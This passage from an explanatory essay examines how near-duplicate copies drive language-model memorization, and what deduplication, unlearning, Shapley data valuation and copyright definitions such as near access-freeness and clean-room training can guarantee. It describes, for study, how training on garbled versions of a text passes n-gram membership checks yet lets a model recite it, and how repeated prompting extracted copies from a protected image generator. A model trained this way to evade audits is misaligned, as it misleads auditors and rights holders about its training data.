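| Copies of the passage in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| One exact copy | 0.59 |
| One exact copy and nine with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
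| One exact copy and nine with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |

Nine copies with four changed tokens were nearly as good as nine exact copies, and even copies with a third of their tokens changed had a clear effect.

A longer study, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, put this on a common scale. If a passage with nine altered copies is as detectable as one with ν exact copies in total, each altered copy is worth

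ρ = (ν − 1) / 9

of an exact copy. In one run with ten tokens replaced, ν was 6.36, so each altered copy counted for about 0.60. Averages for four models from different developers lay between 0.60 and 0.65. With half the tokens replaced, they lay between 0.13 and 0.19.

Shared meaning counted for much less than shared wording. Copies paraphrased by another language model were worth between 0.13 and 0.34, and those that kept more of the original four-word runs were worth more. Copies with 15 tokens replaced at random, which damages the sense, were still worth 0.43. The measure concerns how well the model predicts the exact wording of a passage, so the encyclopedia's summary of the writer's article would contribute little. A model could still learn every fact in the article from the summary without becoming better at reciting the article. Shilov and colleagues caution that larger models trained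 from scratch may rely more on meaning than the small fine-tuned ones they tested.

MinHash misses many of these copies because changing one token changes every 5-gram that contains it. A passage of 100 tokens has 96 5-grams. Ten well-spaced token replacements change 50 of them and leave 46 in common. The two versions then have 146 different 5-grams in total, so J is 46/146, or 0.32. Their edit similarity is 0.9, above the 0.8 threshold, but the program will almost never calculate it. With four well-spaced replacements, J is 0.66 and the pair has about a 9 percent chance of becoming a candidate. The passages also sit inside longer documents that may have nothing else in common, which lowers J further.

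Some developers also delete any run of 50 or more tokens that appears elsewhere in the corpus. This catches a passage quoted in an unrelated document but misses a passage with a change every 25 tokens or so. When Shilov and colleagues spaced four replacements evenly in their 2024 experiment, the longest run shared by any two versions averaged 41 tokens, and the AUC was still 0.86.

Near-copies are common in real corpora, and thousands of near-copies of one passage can remain after deduplication. SlimPajama contains the 627 billion tokens left after near-duplicate documents, about half of the original data, were removed. Shilov and colleagues (2026) picked 100 sequences of 100 tokens that each still occurred about 1,000 times word for word in this corpus. On average, each also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting repeated 50-token runs would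 still leave about 2,500 copies within 20 edits. The researchers extrapolated these counts from a twentieth of the corpus, and the counts don't describe ordinary text because the sequences were deliberately chosen for being heavily repeated.

### Removing the whole group

When copies can stand in for each other, the obvious fix is to remove them together. In the two-copies example, putting both pages in the forget set lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the pair's effect is 1. Shilov and colleagues likewise think unlearning will have to act on groups of related examples.

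This works if someone knows where the group ends, but the experiments show no natural cutoff. As more edits are allowed, the number of copies rises and the value of each one falls gradually. Researchers therefore set different thresholds. Lee and colleagues required an edit similarity above 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues, following the same method, used 0.7 to count near-duplicates in their news corpus.

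Chains of copies make the boundary of what counts as a near-copy even less certain. Suppose a second site copies a 1,000-token article but replaces the first 110 tokens with a new opening, and a third site copies the second version but replaces the last 110 with a new ending. Each neighbouring pair has a J of about 0.80 and an edit similarity of 0.89, so Lee and colleagues' program would almost certainly match both pairs and put all three versions in one group. But the first and third versions have an edit similarity of only 0.78, so the program would not group them without the second.

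Similar wording may also be the wrong test for what a person wants removed. Someone named on one of the alumni site's placeholder pages presumably cares about their name, not the sentences inviting them to register. A rule based on overlap would also remove many other people's pages, so the reference model would never have seen the template. That is a much larger change than never having seen one person's page.

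*AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) describes a team using a chatbot for a confidential project. One member asks it to improve an email summary, another to rewrite some slides, and a third to draft talking points. If the provider trains on their conversations, the model could learn the same secret from all three, even though no two prompts look like copies. Removing only the email conversation would leave the secret in the other two.

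### Sharing the credit

Another repair keeps every page separate and divides the credit for the recital among them. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, did this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Imagine adding the training examples one at a time, in a random order, and retraining after each addition. The credit of an example i is the average improvement when it arrives:

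φᵢ = (1/n!) × (sum over all orders of [V(P ∪ {i}) − V(P)])

Here n is the number of examples, P is the set of examples that arrived before example i, and V is the score of a model trained on a given set. In the two-copies example, whichever copy arrives first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a credit of 1/2. If there are k copies and any one of them is enough to raise the score to 1, each gets 1/k.

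Shapley credits always add up to the whole improvement from training, while leave-one-out effects may not. Unlike counterfactual memorization, they don't depend on a choice of subset size, because they give equal weight to every size. Averaging the score 1 − r over all r from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 again.

But a credit of 1/2 doesn't predict what happens after a deletion. Suppose the model can recite the paragraph only if it trained on both copies. Each copy still gets a credit of 1/2, because whichever is added second makes the recitation possible. But removing either copy now stops the model from reciting the paragraph, whereas in the earlier case it changed nothing. So Shapley credit can't replace a reference model, though it may be a sensible way to divide a payment.

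Data Shapley is awkward even as a way to divide payment. In *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley*, Zheng, Chang and colleagues (2024) proved that if someone duplicates an entire dataset, and the duplicates don't change what the learning method produces, the originals lose half of their credit to the copies. A site that reposted the writer's article would earn as much as she did. Zheng and colleagues' alternative considers only the orders in which originals are added before copies. The writer's page then gets a credit of 1 and the repost gets 0, but someone has to know which page is the original.

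The Shapley value treats every page separately, but we still have to decide where a group ends because the number of pages affects how much credit a group gets. Suppose the model can answer a question about the events if it has trained on either the writer's article or the encyclopedia entry. Each source gets 1/2 of the credit. If another site reposts the article, any one of three pages is sufficient and each gets 1/3. The two copies of the article then get 2/3 together, although the corpus contains no new information.

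People paid by Shapley credit could exploit this. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, warn of "shell company attacks", in which a data provider splits its contribution among several apparent providers to increase its total. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, prove that no rule can both give every registered provider its exact Shapley share and prevent all such gains. In their proof, two providers' data are useful only in combination, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. If one provider splits its data between two names, and all three parts are necessary, each name gets 1/3 and that provider gets 2/3 in total.

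To correct for near-copies, Burnat and Davidson group them, replace each group with a standard version, and then share the credit among the groups. In tests on artificial data, providers who submitted copies or near-copies under several names earned 1.74 times their honest share without grouping and 0.96 times with it. The method needs a similarity threshold, and the best threshold differed between images and text because their similarity scores were on different scales. The method also can't link a provider's names if the data submitted under them don't resemble each other.

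Sharing credit fairly therefore requires deciding which texts count as copies, just as removing a group does. If the repost counts as a copy of the writer's article and the encyclopedia entry does not, the article's group gets half of the credit for the answer. If the entry also counts as a copy, there is only one group, which gets all the credit.

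## Deleting every matching passage and retraining

One way to test a rule for what counts as a copy is to delete every training passage it matches, retrain the model from scratch and check what the new model can still reproduce. This is usually too expensive, but Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did it about thirty times, with models of up to 2.8 billion weights, for *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*.

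*What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025), a conference talk about this work, begins with a journalist who gives a model the first half of a published article and gets back the second half word for word. The journalist concludes that the developer trained on the article and goes to court, where the developer hands over ten trillion tokens of training data. To check whether the data includes the article, the journalist has to define what counts as inclusion.

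### Overlap and completion

Most definitions in use rely on n-grams. In the version Liu and colleagues adopt, a text x is an n-gram member of a corpus D if it shares at least one run of n consecutive tokens with any text in D:

n-grams(x) ∩ n-grams(D) ≠ ∅

Whether a text counts as a member depends on n. Suppose the writer's article begins "The ferry to Stroma ran aground on Tuesday with forty passengers aboard", and each word is one token. The corpus lacks the article but has a page with the same sentence, except that it says Monday instead of Tuesday. The two versions share their first seven words and their last four. The writer's version is therefore a member if n is 7, but not if n is 8 or if n is 12, the length of the whole sentence.

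Now suppose the corpus has no such page, only a report that a trawler "ran aground on Tuesday" off Norway. The writer's sentence is a member at n = 4, because it shares those four words with a report unrelated to the ferry, but it is not a member at n = 5.

A completion test needs only the model. The tester splits a text in two, prompts the model with the first part and compares the output with the second. Liu and colleagues split 50-token sequences in half, had the model choose the most probable token at every step, and counted a success only if all 25 output tokens matched. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a looser version that prompts a model several times with the start of a document and scores how closely the outputs resemble the rest.

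Such tests are based on the idea that a long passage could continue in so many ways that a model would almost never produce the exact words by chance. If that is right, a model retrained without any matching passages should fail the test.

### Retraining without the matches

Liu and colleagues first trained a model with GPT-2's design, an older OpenAI model, on 33.6 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. They gave the model the first 25 tokens of every training document and kept the sequences it completed exactly. For the model with 1.6 billion weights, this left 151,598 sequences.

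They then moved a 50-token window along the whole corpus and deleted the window wherever it shared an n-gram with any of those sequences. With n = 50, this removes only exact copies. Finally, they trained a new model from scratch on what was left and repeated the completion test. These are the results for the 1.6-billion-weight model:

| Deletion rule | Share of corpus left | Sequences the retrained model still completed |
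|---|---|---|
| n = 50 (exact copies) | 99.95% | 40.1% |
| n = 20 | 99.4% | 8.0% |
| n = 10 | 98.4% | 2.6% |
| n = 5 | 69% | 1.1% |

The largest model gave almost the same figures, 40.7 percent after exact deletion and 1.0 percent at n = 5. Doubling the sequence length to 100 tokens made little difference with exact deletion, and the retrained model still completed 43 percent.

The model in the last row of the table was trained on a very different corpus. The filter pools the five-token runs from all the sequences, so a stock phrase in any one of them leads it to delete passages from all over the web, nearly a third of the training data in total. A model trained on the remainder lacks far more than the 151,598 sequences, which may explain some of its failures to complete them.

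Liu and colleagues also checked how much the results depended on the seed. Five models retrained after exact deletion completed between 39.6 and 43.6 percent of the sequences, so the share was fairly stable. But only 22.6 percent of the sequences were completed by all five, so whether a model could still complete a given sequence often depended on the run.

Chance also affected which sequences were tested. Liu and colleagues chose sequences that one particular model completed, and a second model trained on the same full corpus would probably have failed to complete some of them. They did not train that second model, so the 60 percent that disappeared after exact deletion includes an unknown number that would have disappeared even without the deletion.

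Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the exact-deletion experiment on a larger corpus. They first chose 1,000 sequences that OLMo-2-1B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, could complete at a checkpoint saved after step 90,000 of its original training run. They then retrained the model for 100,000 steps on 210 billion tokens, a shorter run than the original. They replaced every training sequence that contained one of the 1,000 with other training text, which kept the amount of training the same. The retrained model still completed 74.4 percent of the 1,000 sequences.

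Many of their sequences came from software licences and a genealogy site's standard text. Programmers paste licences into files with a different year or name each time, which probably explains why deleting exact copies did so little. Bordt and Pawelczyk also found that the original model completed the most sequences at the checkpoint they had used to choose them and fewer at other points in training, as expected if luck played a part in the choice.

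### What the retrained models still completed

The Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution was one of the sequences that survived exact deletion. Liu and colleagues searched the corpus for similar passages. One they found left out a comma and wrote "state" without a capital, and another replaced a few words with an ellipsis. Either change is enough to prevent a 50-token match. A page from a word-game site survived the n = 20 filter because the site builds a page for every word in its dictionary from one template. Altered copies like these, described in the previous section, teach a model nearly as much as exact ones.

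The search took so much computation that they ran it for only six sequences, two for each of the three looser filters. All six had neighbours within 20 token edits. Six is a small sample, and 20 edits is a lot for a passage of 50 tokens, but the table supports the same explanation. Deleting passages that shared a run of 20 tokens, rather than only exact copies, removed another 0.6 percent of the corpus and eliminated four fifths of the survivors.

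As the filter became stricter, the surviving passages became more predictable. At n = 5, they included alphabetical indexes, the ten times table, headings numbered "Part 1, Part 2, Part 3", and days of the week with their dates. A model can continue a list like these without having seen it.

One of the texts the model could still complete after retraining with the strictest filter was a list of US presidents. Given the terms of office of George Washington and the start of John Adams's, it correctly continued with Thomas Jefferson and James Madison and their dates. A counting rule can't produce those dates, so the model presumably learned them from passages worded differently enough to escape the filter.

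To measure the shift from remembered text to predictable patterns, Liu and colleagues gave the surviving prompts to two models trained on different data, the original GPT-2 XL and one they trained on a separate part of FineWeb-Edu. If a model trained on different documents produces the same 25 tokens, any similar model would probably produce them too. They also asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge whether each survivor was a simple pattern. All three measures rose as the filter became stricter.

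Liu and colleagues acknowledge that none of these methods cleanly separates memory from prediction. Different parts of the web contain many of the same famous texts, so two models can agree because both memorized the same text. For example, the instructions to Gemini include a well-known joke about a Cambridge study, written with the letters of most words out of order. The original model, the model retrained after exact deletion and GPT-2 XL all completed it, misspellings included. Liu and colleagues labelled it as memorized text, although the agreement test would have counted it as a pattern.

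### A text the model learns from garbled versions

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues added training text instead of removing it. They took recent texts, such as part of a *New York Times* article about the sprinter Noah Lyles, and generated up to 2,000 garbled versions of each. Every version kept some of the text but changed enough to break up the runs that an n-gram search looks for. The changes fell in different places each time, so a model trained on many versions could learn what they had in common.

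After brief fine-tuning on only the garbled versions, models from two families, with 0.5 to 9 billion weights, could often produce the original text, sometimes word for word, even though it was never in the fine-tuning data by the n-gram rule. Some kinds of garbling worked much better than others, and larger models generally succeeded more often.

This case is artificial, and Liu and colleagues could not reproduce the effect with naturally occurring text. But it means that a developer's training data could pass an n-gram check and still produce a model that recites the text, whether the text is an article or the answers to a benchmark.

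### Was the rule too narrow, or the test wrong?

If the Sixth Amendment stayed in the corpus with one comma missing, it seems odd to claim that the retrained model had never seen it. On this reading, the experiment exposed a bad deletion rule and left the link between seeing and reciting intact. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue for it directly, and Percy Liang, an author of the first paper, is also an author of this one. They count a sequence s as a member if the corpus contains any sequence of the same length within a chosen distance ε of it:

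membership(s) = 1 if some y in D has d(y, s) ≤ ε, and 0 otherwise

The distance d could be the number of token edits. Cooper and colleagues object that Liu and colleagues left near-duplicates in the corpus but treated the deleted sequences as unseen, which made ordinary memorization look like a counterexample. The two groups disagree less about the facts than this suggests, because Liu and colleagues had already described many survivors as members under a different definition.

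The objection accounts for most of the 40 percent but not for the last 1 percent. If someone changes nine tokens in a 50-token sequence, the other 41 fall into at most ten unbroken runs, so at least one run has five or more tokens. The n = 5 filter would therefore have caught every copy with fewer than ten changes. The sequences in the last 1 percent would count as members only if ε were at least ten, a fifth of the sequence length.

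Cooper and colleagues address predictable text separately, by measuring how often a model completes comparable passages it can't have seen. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated 2024, after that data ended. Given 50 tokens, the model produced the next ten exactly for 7.5 percent of the older passages and about 1.8 percent of the newer ones. So prediction alone could explain roughly a quarter of the apparent memorization. When they required 50 tokens instead of ten, the model completed 0.74 percent of the older passages and one of the newer ones, which contained earlier text.

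They turn this comparison into a test of a single passage. Score the passage by how probable the model makes it, score N unseen passages of the same kind, and calculate

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 5,000 unseen passages score as high as the writer's paragraph, p is 5/5,001, or about 0.001. A paragraph of her own prose could plausibly score that high only if the model had memorized it, whereas a list of numbered headings would score no higher than other such lists. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal companion to this work, warns that without a valid procedure, people could mistake chance output for evidence of memorization.

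The guarantee assumes that an unseen passage would behave like the others in the comparison. Someone who plants garbled versions of a text in the training data breaks that assumption. The model would give the text a very high probability, and the test would report a close copy in the corpus when there was none within ε. The distance ε has to be fixed before the test, because raising it after each surprise to include the garbled versions would make it true by definition that models recite only what they have seen.

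The alternative reading is that reciting a text is the wrong test of having seen it. The garbled versions and the list of presidents support this, and so do cases where tests miss text that was in the training data. Cooper and colleagues stress that a model's failure to complete a passage is no evidence that the passage was absent. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) measures membership by the number of copies in the training data, using two model families whose developers publish all of that data. At one to 1,000 copies, tests based on the model's loss showed no effect beyond noise, and they began to work only above that. The writer's article could therefore have been in the corpus hundreds of times without those tests detecting it.

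Each reading suits a different question. A company that wants to know whether its model will recite the article should run the completion test, whatever the corpus contains. Liu and colleagues caution that even perfect unlearning may not prevent recital, since their retrained models met the usual standard for unlearning and still recited some of the deleted text. In a dispute about what the company trained on, a recital of 25 or more unpredictable tokens is good evidence that the corpus contained the article or a close copy, but it can't show which.

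### Who knew the text

Liu and colleagues think membership rules fail because they look only at the dataset and ignore what the people who built it knew, so a better measure of distance wouldn't solve the problem. Nobody could have produced thousands of garbled versions of the Lyles article without having the article. The information got into the training data through the way someone prepared it, and comparing strings doesn't reveal that. In the talk, Liu describes membership as a matter of "regions" rather than "points", and says a definition should consider, among other things, where the data came from and how it was preprocessed.

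This diagnosis fits the second experiment better than the first. In the first, nobody altered the Sixth Amendment to get it past a filter, and a somewhat looser rule would have caught the copies. The diagnosis also has the awkward consequence that two models could be identical even though only one had "seen" the article. This could happen if two developers trained on identical files, which one had derived from the article and the other had obtained by an extraordinary coincidence.

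For the writer, though, a rule about origins would make a distinction that measuring overlap can't. The reposts, the columnist's quotation and the encyclopedia's summary all derive from her article, so they would go into the forget set. A rival reporter's independent account of the same events would stay in the training data, even if it shared more of her phrases than the summary does. To apply the rule, the company would need to know where each page got its information. Web pages seldom record this, so the company would have to guess, mainly from how much the texts overlap.

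## One song, one book, and copyright's clean room

Text from a famous creative work turns up on pages that few people would think to check. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, searched for the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", Rick Astley's 1987 hit, in documents that the developers of Olmo 3, a family of open models, had gathered for a middle stage of training. They found them on lyrics sites, but also in a Python program, a *Baltimore Sun* report on a flash mob, a Stack Overflow answer that used them as filler text, and a restaurant review that included the chorus in a paragraph about a sandwich.

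Jha and colleagues define a work's corpus footprint as all the passages that can support a model's recital of it. They measure the part that exact matching can find using coverage, the share of the work's words that lie inside a run of at least n words also found in the corpus. The song's coverage was 94.2 percent at n = 5 and 56.4 percent at n = 25, and the matches came from at least 147 documents.

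Coverage is a rough guide to the footprint. The search misses all paraphrases, and it misses some copies because a change in capitals or spacing breaks a match. But the song's title is five words long, so at n = 5 a page that only names the song can match. The counts also don't show which documents a model learned the words from.

A work and a corpus can come to share words in two ways. In outward diffusion, people copy, quote and discuss a work after its release, sometimes quickly. Morgan Wallen's "Smile" came out on 31 December 2024, and a public archive of the web from January 2025 already covered all of it at n = 50, with some runs occurring at least 10,000 times. In inward diffusion, a new work uses words already in circulation. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd came out after the Olmo documents' cutoff of December 2024, yet its coverage at n = 7 was about 20 percent because it quotes a poem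 from 1910. A model could recite those lines without any trace of the song in its training data, and a company that deleted every match for the song would delete the poem too.

### Suppressing fifty works at a time

CleanSlate, a benchmark by Jha and colleagues, tests whether a company could take a request that names a work, find the right passages and use unlearning to make a model stop reciting the work. It contains 4,616 songs from the US Billboard charts between 1970 and 2025, and 50 books, most from Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Nobody retrained a model without the songs, so there is no reference model to compare the results with.

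To score a work, they slide a window along its text ten characters at a time. The first 100 characters are the prompt x, and the next 100 are the continuation z. The model's probability of producing z exactly is the product of its probabilities for each token:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x, z₁) · p(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

A window is extractable if this probability is at least 0.001. A hundred characters of English is about 25 tokens, so the model has to give each correct token a probability of about 76 percent on average. At that threshold, someone who sampled 1,000 continuations would have a 63 percent chance of getting the exact text at least once. A work counts as extractable for a given model if at least 5 percent of its windows are.

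The request named 50 extractable works for each of six models, except for one small model that had only 38. Jha and colleagues collected forget sets with two kinds of search. One was BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The other looked for the longest exact matches. They cut the results into 200-character windows and kept at most 128 for each work. For comparison, they also made a forget set from the works' own text, using the same windows they later scored.

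They then tried three unlearning methods. SimNPO trains the model to give the continuations a lower probability. UNDIAL trains it to imitate a frozen copy of itself, after lowering the copy's score for each correct token. RMU pushes the model's internal activity on the passages towards a random pattern. These are the average results for three models with 7 to 8 billion weights:

| Source of the forget set | Method | Fall in extractable windows, requested works | Fall in extractable windows, other works |
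|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 search of pretraining data | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% |
| BM25 search of pretraining data | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% |
| BM25 search of pretraining data | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% |
| The works' own text | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% |
| The works' own text | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% |
| The works' own text | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% |

The effect of the same forget set varied widely with the unlearning method. For the smallest Olmo model, the BM25 set removed 1 percent of the requested works' extractable windows with SimNPO and 97.8 percent with UNDIAL, so a weak result doesn't prove that the search missed the footprint. The searches also covered only Olmo's data. Meta and Alibaba haven't published the training data for Llama and Qwen, the other two models in the table, so for those models the forget set was a guess at what they had trained on.

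No combination came close to suppressing only the requested works. Jha and colleagues suspect that works support each other through shared idioms and stock phrases, which may be part of the reason. But the text they used to preserve the models' other abilities came from Wikipedia, so training did not reward a model for keeping other lyrics, and it may have learned not to continue songs in general. With the works' own text and SimNPO, other songs lost 99.5 percent of their extractable windows and other books lost 66.9 percent, though each request included only one or two books on average.

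A model trained without 50 works would presumably still reproduce most of the others, so on this measure the unlearned models are far from any plausible reference model. A fall of 100 percent for the requested works may also be too much, because a model can give a high probability to text it never saw. Two of the models finished training before "Drive", another song by The Weeknd, came out in 2025, and both gave a high probability to windows from its chorus, which repeats itself so closely that the prompt nearly contains the continuation. A model can also score well because it no longer works. RMU with the BM25 set removed 97 percent of the requested windows from Llama, but Llama's score on a school mathematics test fell from 51 percent to 2 percent.

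### A missing file and a work nobody wrote

Jha and colleagues wanted to remove a work's wording from models but keep the facts about it, so they also wrote 12,088 questions about the songs and books. One question is where the Dursleys make Harry sleep in *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and the answer is the cupboard under the stairs. A model that had never trained on the book could still answer correctly, because many other pages mention the cupboard. The question would have no answer if J. K. Rowling had never written the book.

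"Never seen" can therefore refer to a corpus without certain files or to a world without the work. The song gives at least three versions:

| Text | Without the lyrics page | Without any passage that copies the lyrics | If the song had never been written |
|---|---|---|---|
| A page of lyrics | Gone | Gone | Never existed |
| The review with the chorus in it | Stays | Gone, or has a gap | Exists, with something else in place of the chorus |
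| An article that mentions the song without quoting it | Stays | Stays | Doesn't mention it |

A company can produce the corpora in the two middle columns by deleting text, if it can find the text. It can't produce the corpus in the last column, because it would have to know what the reviewer would have written about the sandwich instead, and whether the flash mob would have danced to another song or not gathered at all. It would have to simulate the answers, as with the reader who asked a news site to delete their record.

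Training only on text older than the work comes closest to ensuring that a model has never seen it. For a new song, any model trained before its release will do, and that model's training data could still include the 1910 poem in "Red Terror". For a song from 1987, this approach would exclude nearly the whole web from training.

Copyright law needs a standard between these extremes. It doesn't require a songwriter to have avoided every indirect influence of Rick Astley, and it lets anyone use the facts and ideas in a work. But someone who copies a song's chorus from a restaurant review that quotes it has still copied the song. Two groups of theorists have tried to formally define what it means for a model to have had no access to a work.

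### Near access-freeness

To prove copying in the United States, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets write the same poem without knowing of each other, neither has copied, and each can hold a copyright. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, used this idea to limit what a model may produce. For every copyrighted work C, they assume a "safe" model that trained without access to C. A model p is k-near access-free if, for every work C, prompt x and output y,

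p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

This is the strictest version of their definition. No output can be more than 2ᵏ times as likely as it would be from the safe model. Adding up all the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives

p(similar to C | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(similar to C | x)

Suppose the safe model has one chance in a trillion of producing Astley's chorus. If k is 10, the actual model has at most about one chance in a billion. But if the safe model trained on the sandwich review and produces the chorus 30 percent of the time, even k = 2 gives a limit of 120 percent, which doesn't constrain the actual model. The limit also fails to constrain it if a user pastes the lyrics into the prompt and asks the model to repeat them. Vyas and colleagues accept that result, since a word processor would also reproduce pasted text.

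The obvious safe model is a reference model retrained without C, but that would take one training run for each work. Vyas and colleagues instead split the corpus in two and train a model on each half, q₁ and q₂. If a work is in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it. They then combine the two:

p(y | x) = min(q₁(y | x), q₂(y | x)) / Z(x)

Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose q₁ recites one song half the time, q₂ recites a different song half the time, and they otherwise behave identically. Each song has zero probability under one of the two models, so the combined model never recites either. Z(x) is 1/2, so every other output is twice as likely as under q₁ or q₂, and k is 1.

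This works only if each copyrighted work appears in a single training item. If 147 documents containing the song's words are split at random into two halves, the chance that either half gets none of them is about 1 in 10⁴⁴. Vyas and colleagues have a version for works that appear in up to m items, which uses m + 1 shards so that at least one must lack the work. For the song, that could mean 148 models, each trained on less than 1 percent of the corpus.

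They also suggest removing near-duplicates, or keeping documents with similar content or the same author together. Neither kind of grouping would put a sandwich review with a lyrics page. In their own image experiment, the training set contained many copies of two pictures, but they knew which two and put them in different halves. A variant of the method that rejects suspicious outputs discarded 3.5 percent of the model's pictures, and none of the 2,000 it accepted was a copy.

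Another option, used in *Anchored Decoding* (2026), is to train the safe model only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, the method mixes the safe model's probabilities with those of a more capable model, and a budget limits how far the result can move from the safe model. Checking licences is easier than checking that a song is absent, but openly licensed text can still contain the song. Stack Overflow publishes its users' answers under a Creative Commons licence, so the answer with Astley's lyrics could enter such a corpus. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar case with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. It could still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because some of the images were people's own photographs of the character.

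*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that, even with a perfect safe model, the combined model can output a whole book when prompted with a description of its ideas. In the proof, each half-model has a table linking descriptions to works. The model whose half contains the book returns it with certainty, while the other spreads small probabilities over every possible text. Only the book has a probability above zero under both, so the combined model returns it every time. The rescaling makes k so large for that prompt that the model can satisfy the inequality without protecting the book.

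Even if k is small for every prompt, each reply can reveal a little of the training data, and a user who sends enough prompts can piece it together. Cohen built these models as demonstrations, and grants that near access-freeness may help in many ordinary settings. But Cohen also discusses an attack on a real image generator, in which Li, Shen and Kawaguchi repeatedly prompted a protected model with a picture's original caption and kept the closest result. This raised the chance of a copy from 0.40 to 13.64 percent. They had changed the protection method somewhat, so the original guarantee may not apply to their test.

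### The clean room, step by step

Cohen's own definition is named after an engineering practice. A company that wants to make a compatible product gives its engineers a description of what the existing product does but keeps them away from the product itself. If the two products turn out alike, the company can show that its engineers worked independently. Cohen imagines a person using a model under the same conditions.

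The definition starts from a relation between works. A work w stems from a work c if w depends on c in a way that matters for copyright. Every work stems from itself, and no work can stem from a later one. For a dataset D, Cohen then defines

scrub(D, c) = all the items in D that do not stem from c

Suppose the same person uses two models, one trained on D and the other trained by the same procedure on scrub(D, c). The person can send as many prompts as they like, use anything they already know and edit the replies. Only the final text counts. This setup covers repeated prompting, which near access-freeness does not.

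A user is β-blameless if, for every copyrighted work c and whatever the user already knows,

Pr[the text made in the clean room is substantially similar to c] ≤ β

The full definition applies the same limit to the chance of resembling any copyrighted work that nothing in D stems from. A user who pastes in the lyrics and asks for them back is not blameless, because they would get a copy in the clean room too. A user who asks for a cheerful song about loyalty would almost never get Astley's chorus in the clean room, so if the real model produces it, the training is responsible.

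A training procedure is (κ, β)-clean if, for every β-blameless user,

Pr[the text made with the real model is substantially similar to any copyrighted work] ≤ κ

The promise is therefore about people as well as models. Anyone careful enough in the clean room is nearly as safe outside it. Nobody, including the user, can check that a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, beyond observing that they do so every day.

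Cohen proves that differentially private training meets this definition if the dataset is "golden", meaning that at most one item stems from any copyrighted work. That item may be the work itself or a parody of it, but the dataset can't contain both. The guarantee is

κ = (A · N + 1) · β + N · δ

A is e^ε, the same factor as in approximate unlearning, but here ε and δ limit the influence of any one training item. N is the number of copyrighted works that something in D stems from. If ε is 5, A is about 148. With 200,000 such works and δ = 0, a user needs a β of about three in a billion to keep the risk of copying below one in ten. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could reach a β between one in a million and one in a billion, and calls the result mostly theoretical for large datasets.

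The song breaks the golden condition many times over. If m items stem from a work, the privacy factor rises from A to A^m. Even at ε = 0.1, the factor grows from about 1.1 for one item to about 2.4 million for 147.

### Who decides what stems from what

Some cases are easy. The lyrics page and the Python program containing the lyrics stem from the song. The 1910 poem doesn't stem from "Red Terror", so it stays in the clean room, although a word-matching filter would delete it. A page that only names Astley's song probably stays too, since US copyright doesn't cover titles and short phrases.

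The relation is also narrower than a rule that removes everything derived from a work. The encyclopedia entry about the writer's article takes its facts from her, but copyright protects her wording and not her facts, so an entry in entirely different words would normally stay. The relation can also be wider than a test of overlap, because Harry Potter fan fiction may share no sentence with the novels and still be a derivative work. It is harder to say whether a very detailed plot summary is one.

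Cohen's definition takes the relation as given by law and leaves whoever prepares the data to apply it in such cases. Cohen thinks experts could do this for tens of thousands of items, at considerable expense, but calls it "hopeless" for a dataset large enough to train a general model from scratch. A developer could also commission new works or require its suppliers to record what each item is based on.

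Searching a corpus for the work itself isn't enough, because a corpus without a single lyrics page can still contain the sandwich review and the flash mob report, which both stem from the song. Saha, Huang and colleagues build their framework around this problem in *The Access–Similarity Lens*. They start from the set of training items that share a work's protected expression, which may not include the work itself and whose members may not be known in advance. They also object that outsiders can't audit a claim of near access-freeness or clean-room protection. They propose instead that a plaintiff try to tell whether a model was trained with or without those items, and try to reconstruct the work from the model. An outsider can disprove a developer's claim by doing better at either task than the claim allows. But running the comparison on a real corpus still requires finding the items first.

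Under Cohen's proposal for disputes, the developer would pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data, and experts for both sides would examine the data to find out. A court would have to trace one song after a complaint, instead of every work in the corpus beforehand.

### What happens to lawful quotation

A newspaper can often lawfully quote a line of a song, but its article still stems from the song, and neither definition exempts it. Scrubbing the corpus would remove the whole flash mob report, including facts that anyone may use. A company could treat each passage as a separate item and cut only the quoted lines, but the model would then train on an incomplete report.

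Elkin-Koren, Hacohen, Livni and Moran argue that formal guarantees of this kind are too strict because they exclude lawful uses, and too lenient when copies and snippets remain elsewhere in the data. Cohen agrees that no formula can replace copyright law, and chooses a condition that is too strict. It can still guarantee that blameless users rarely copy, even though it removes more than the law requires, whereas leaving the quotations in may guarantee nothing.

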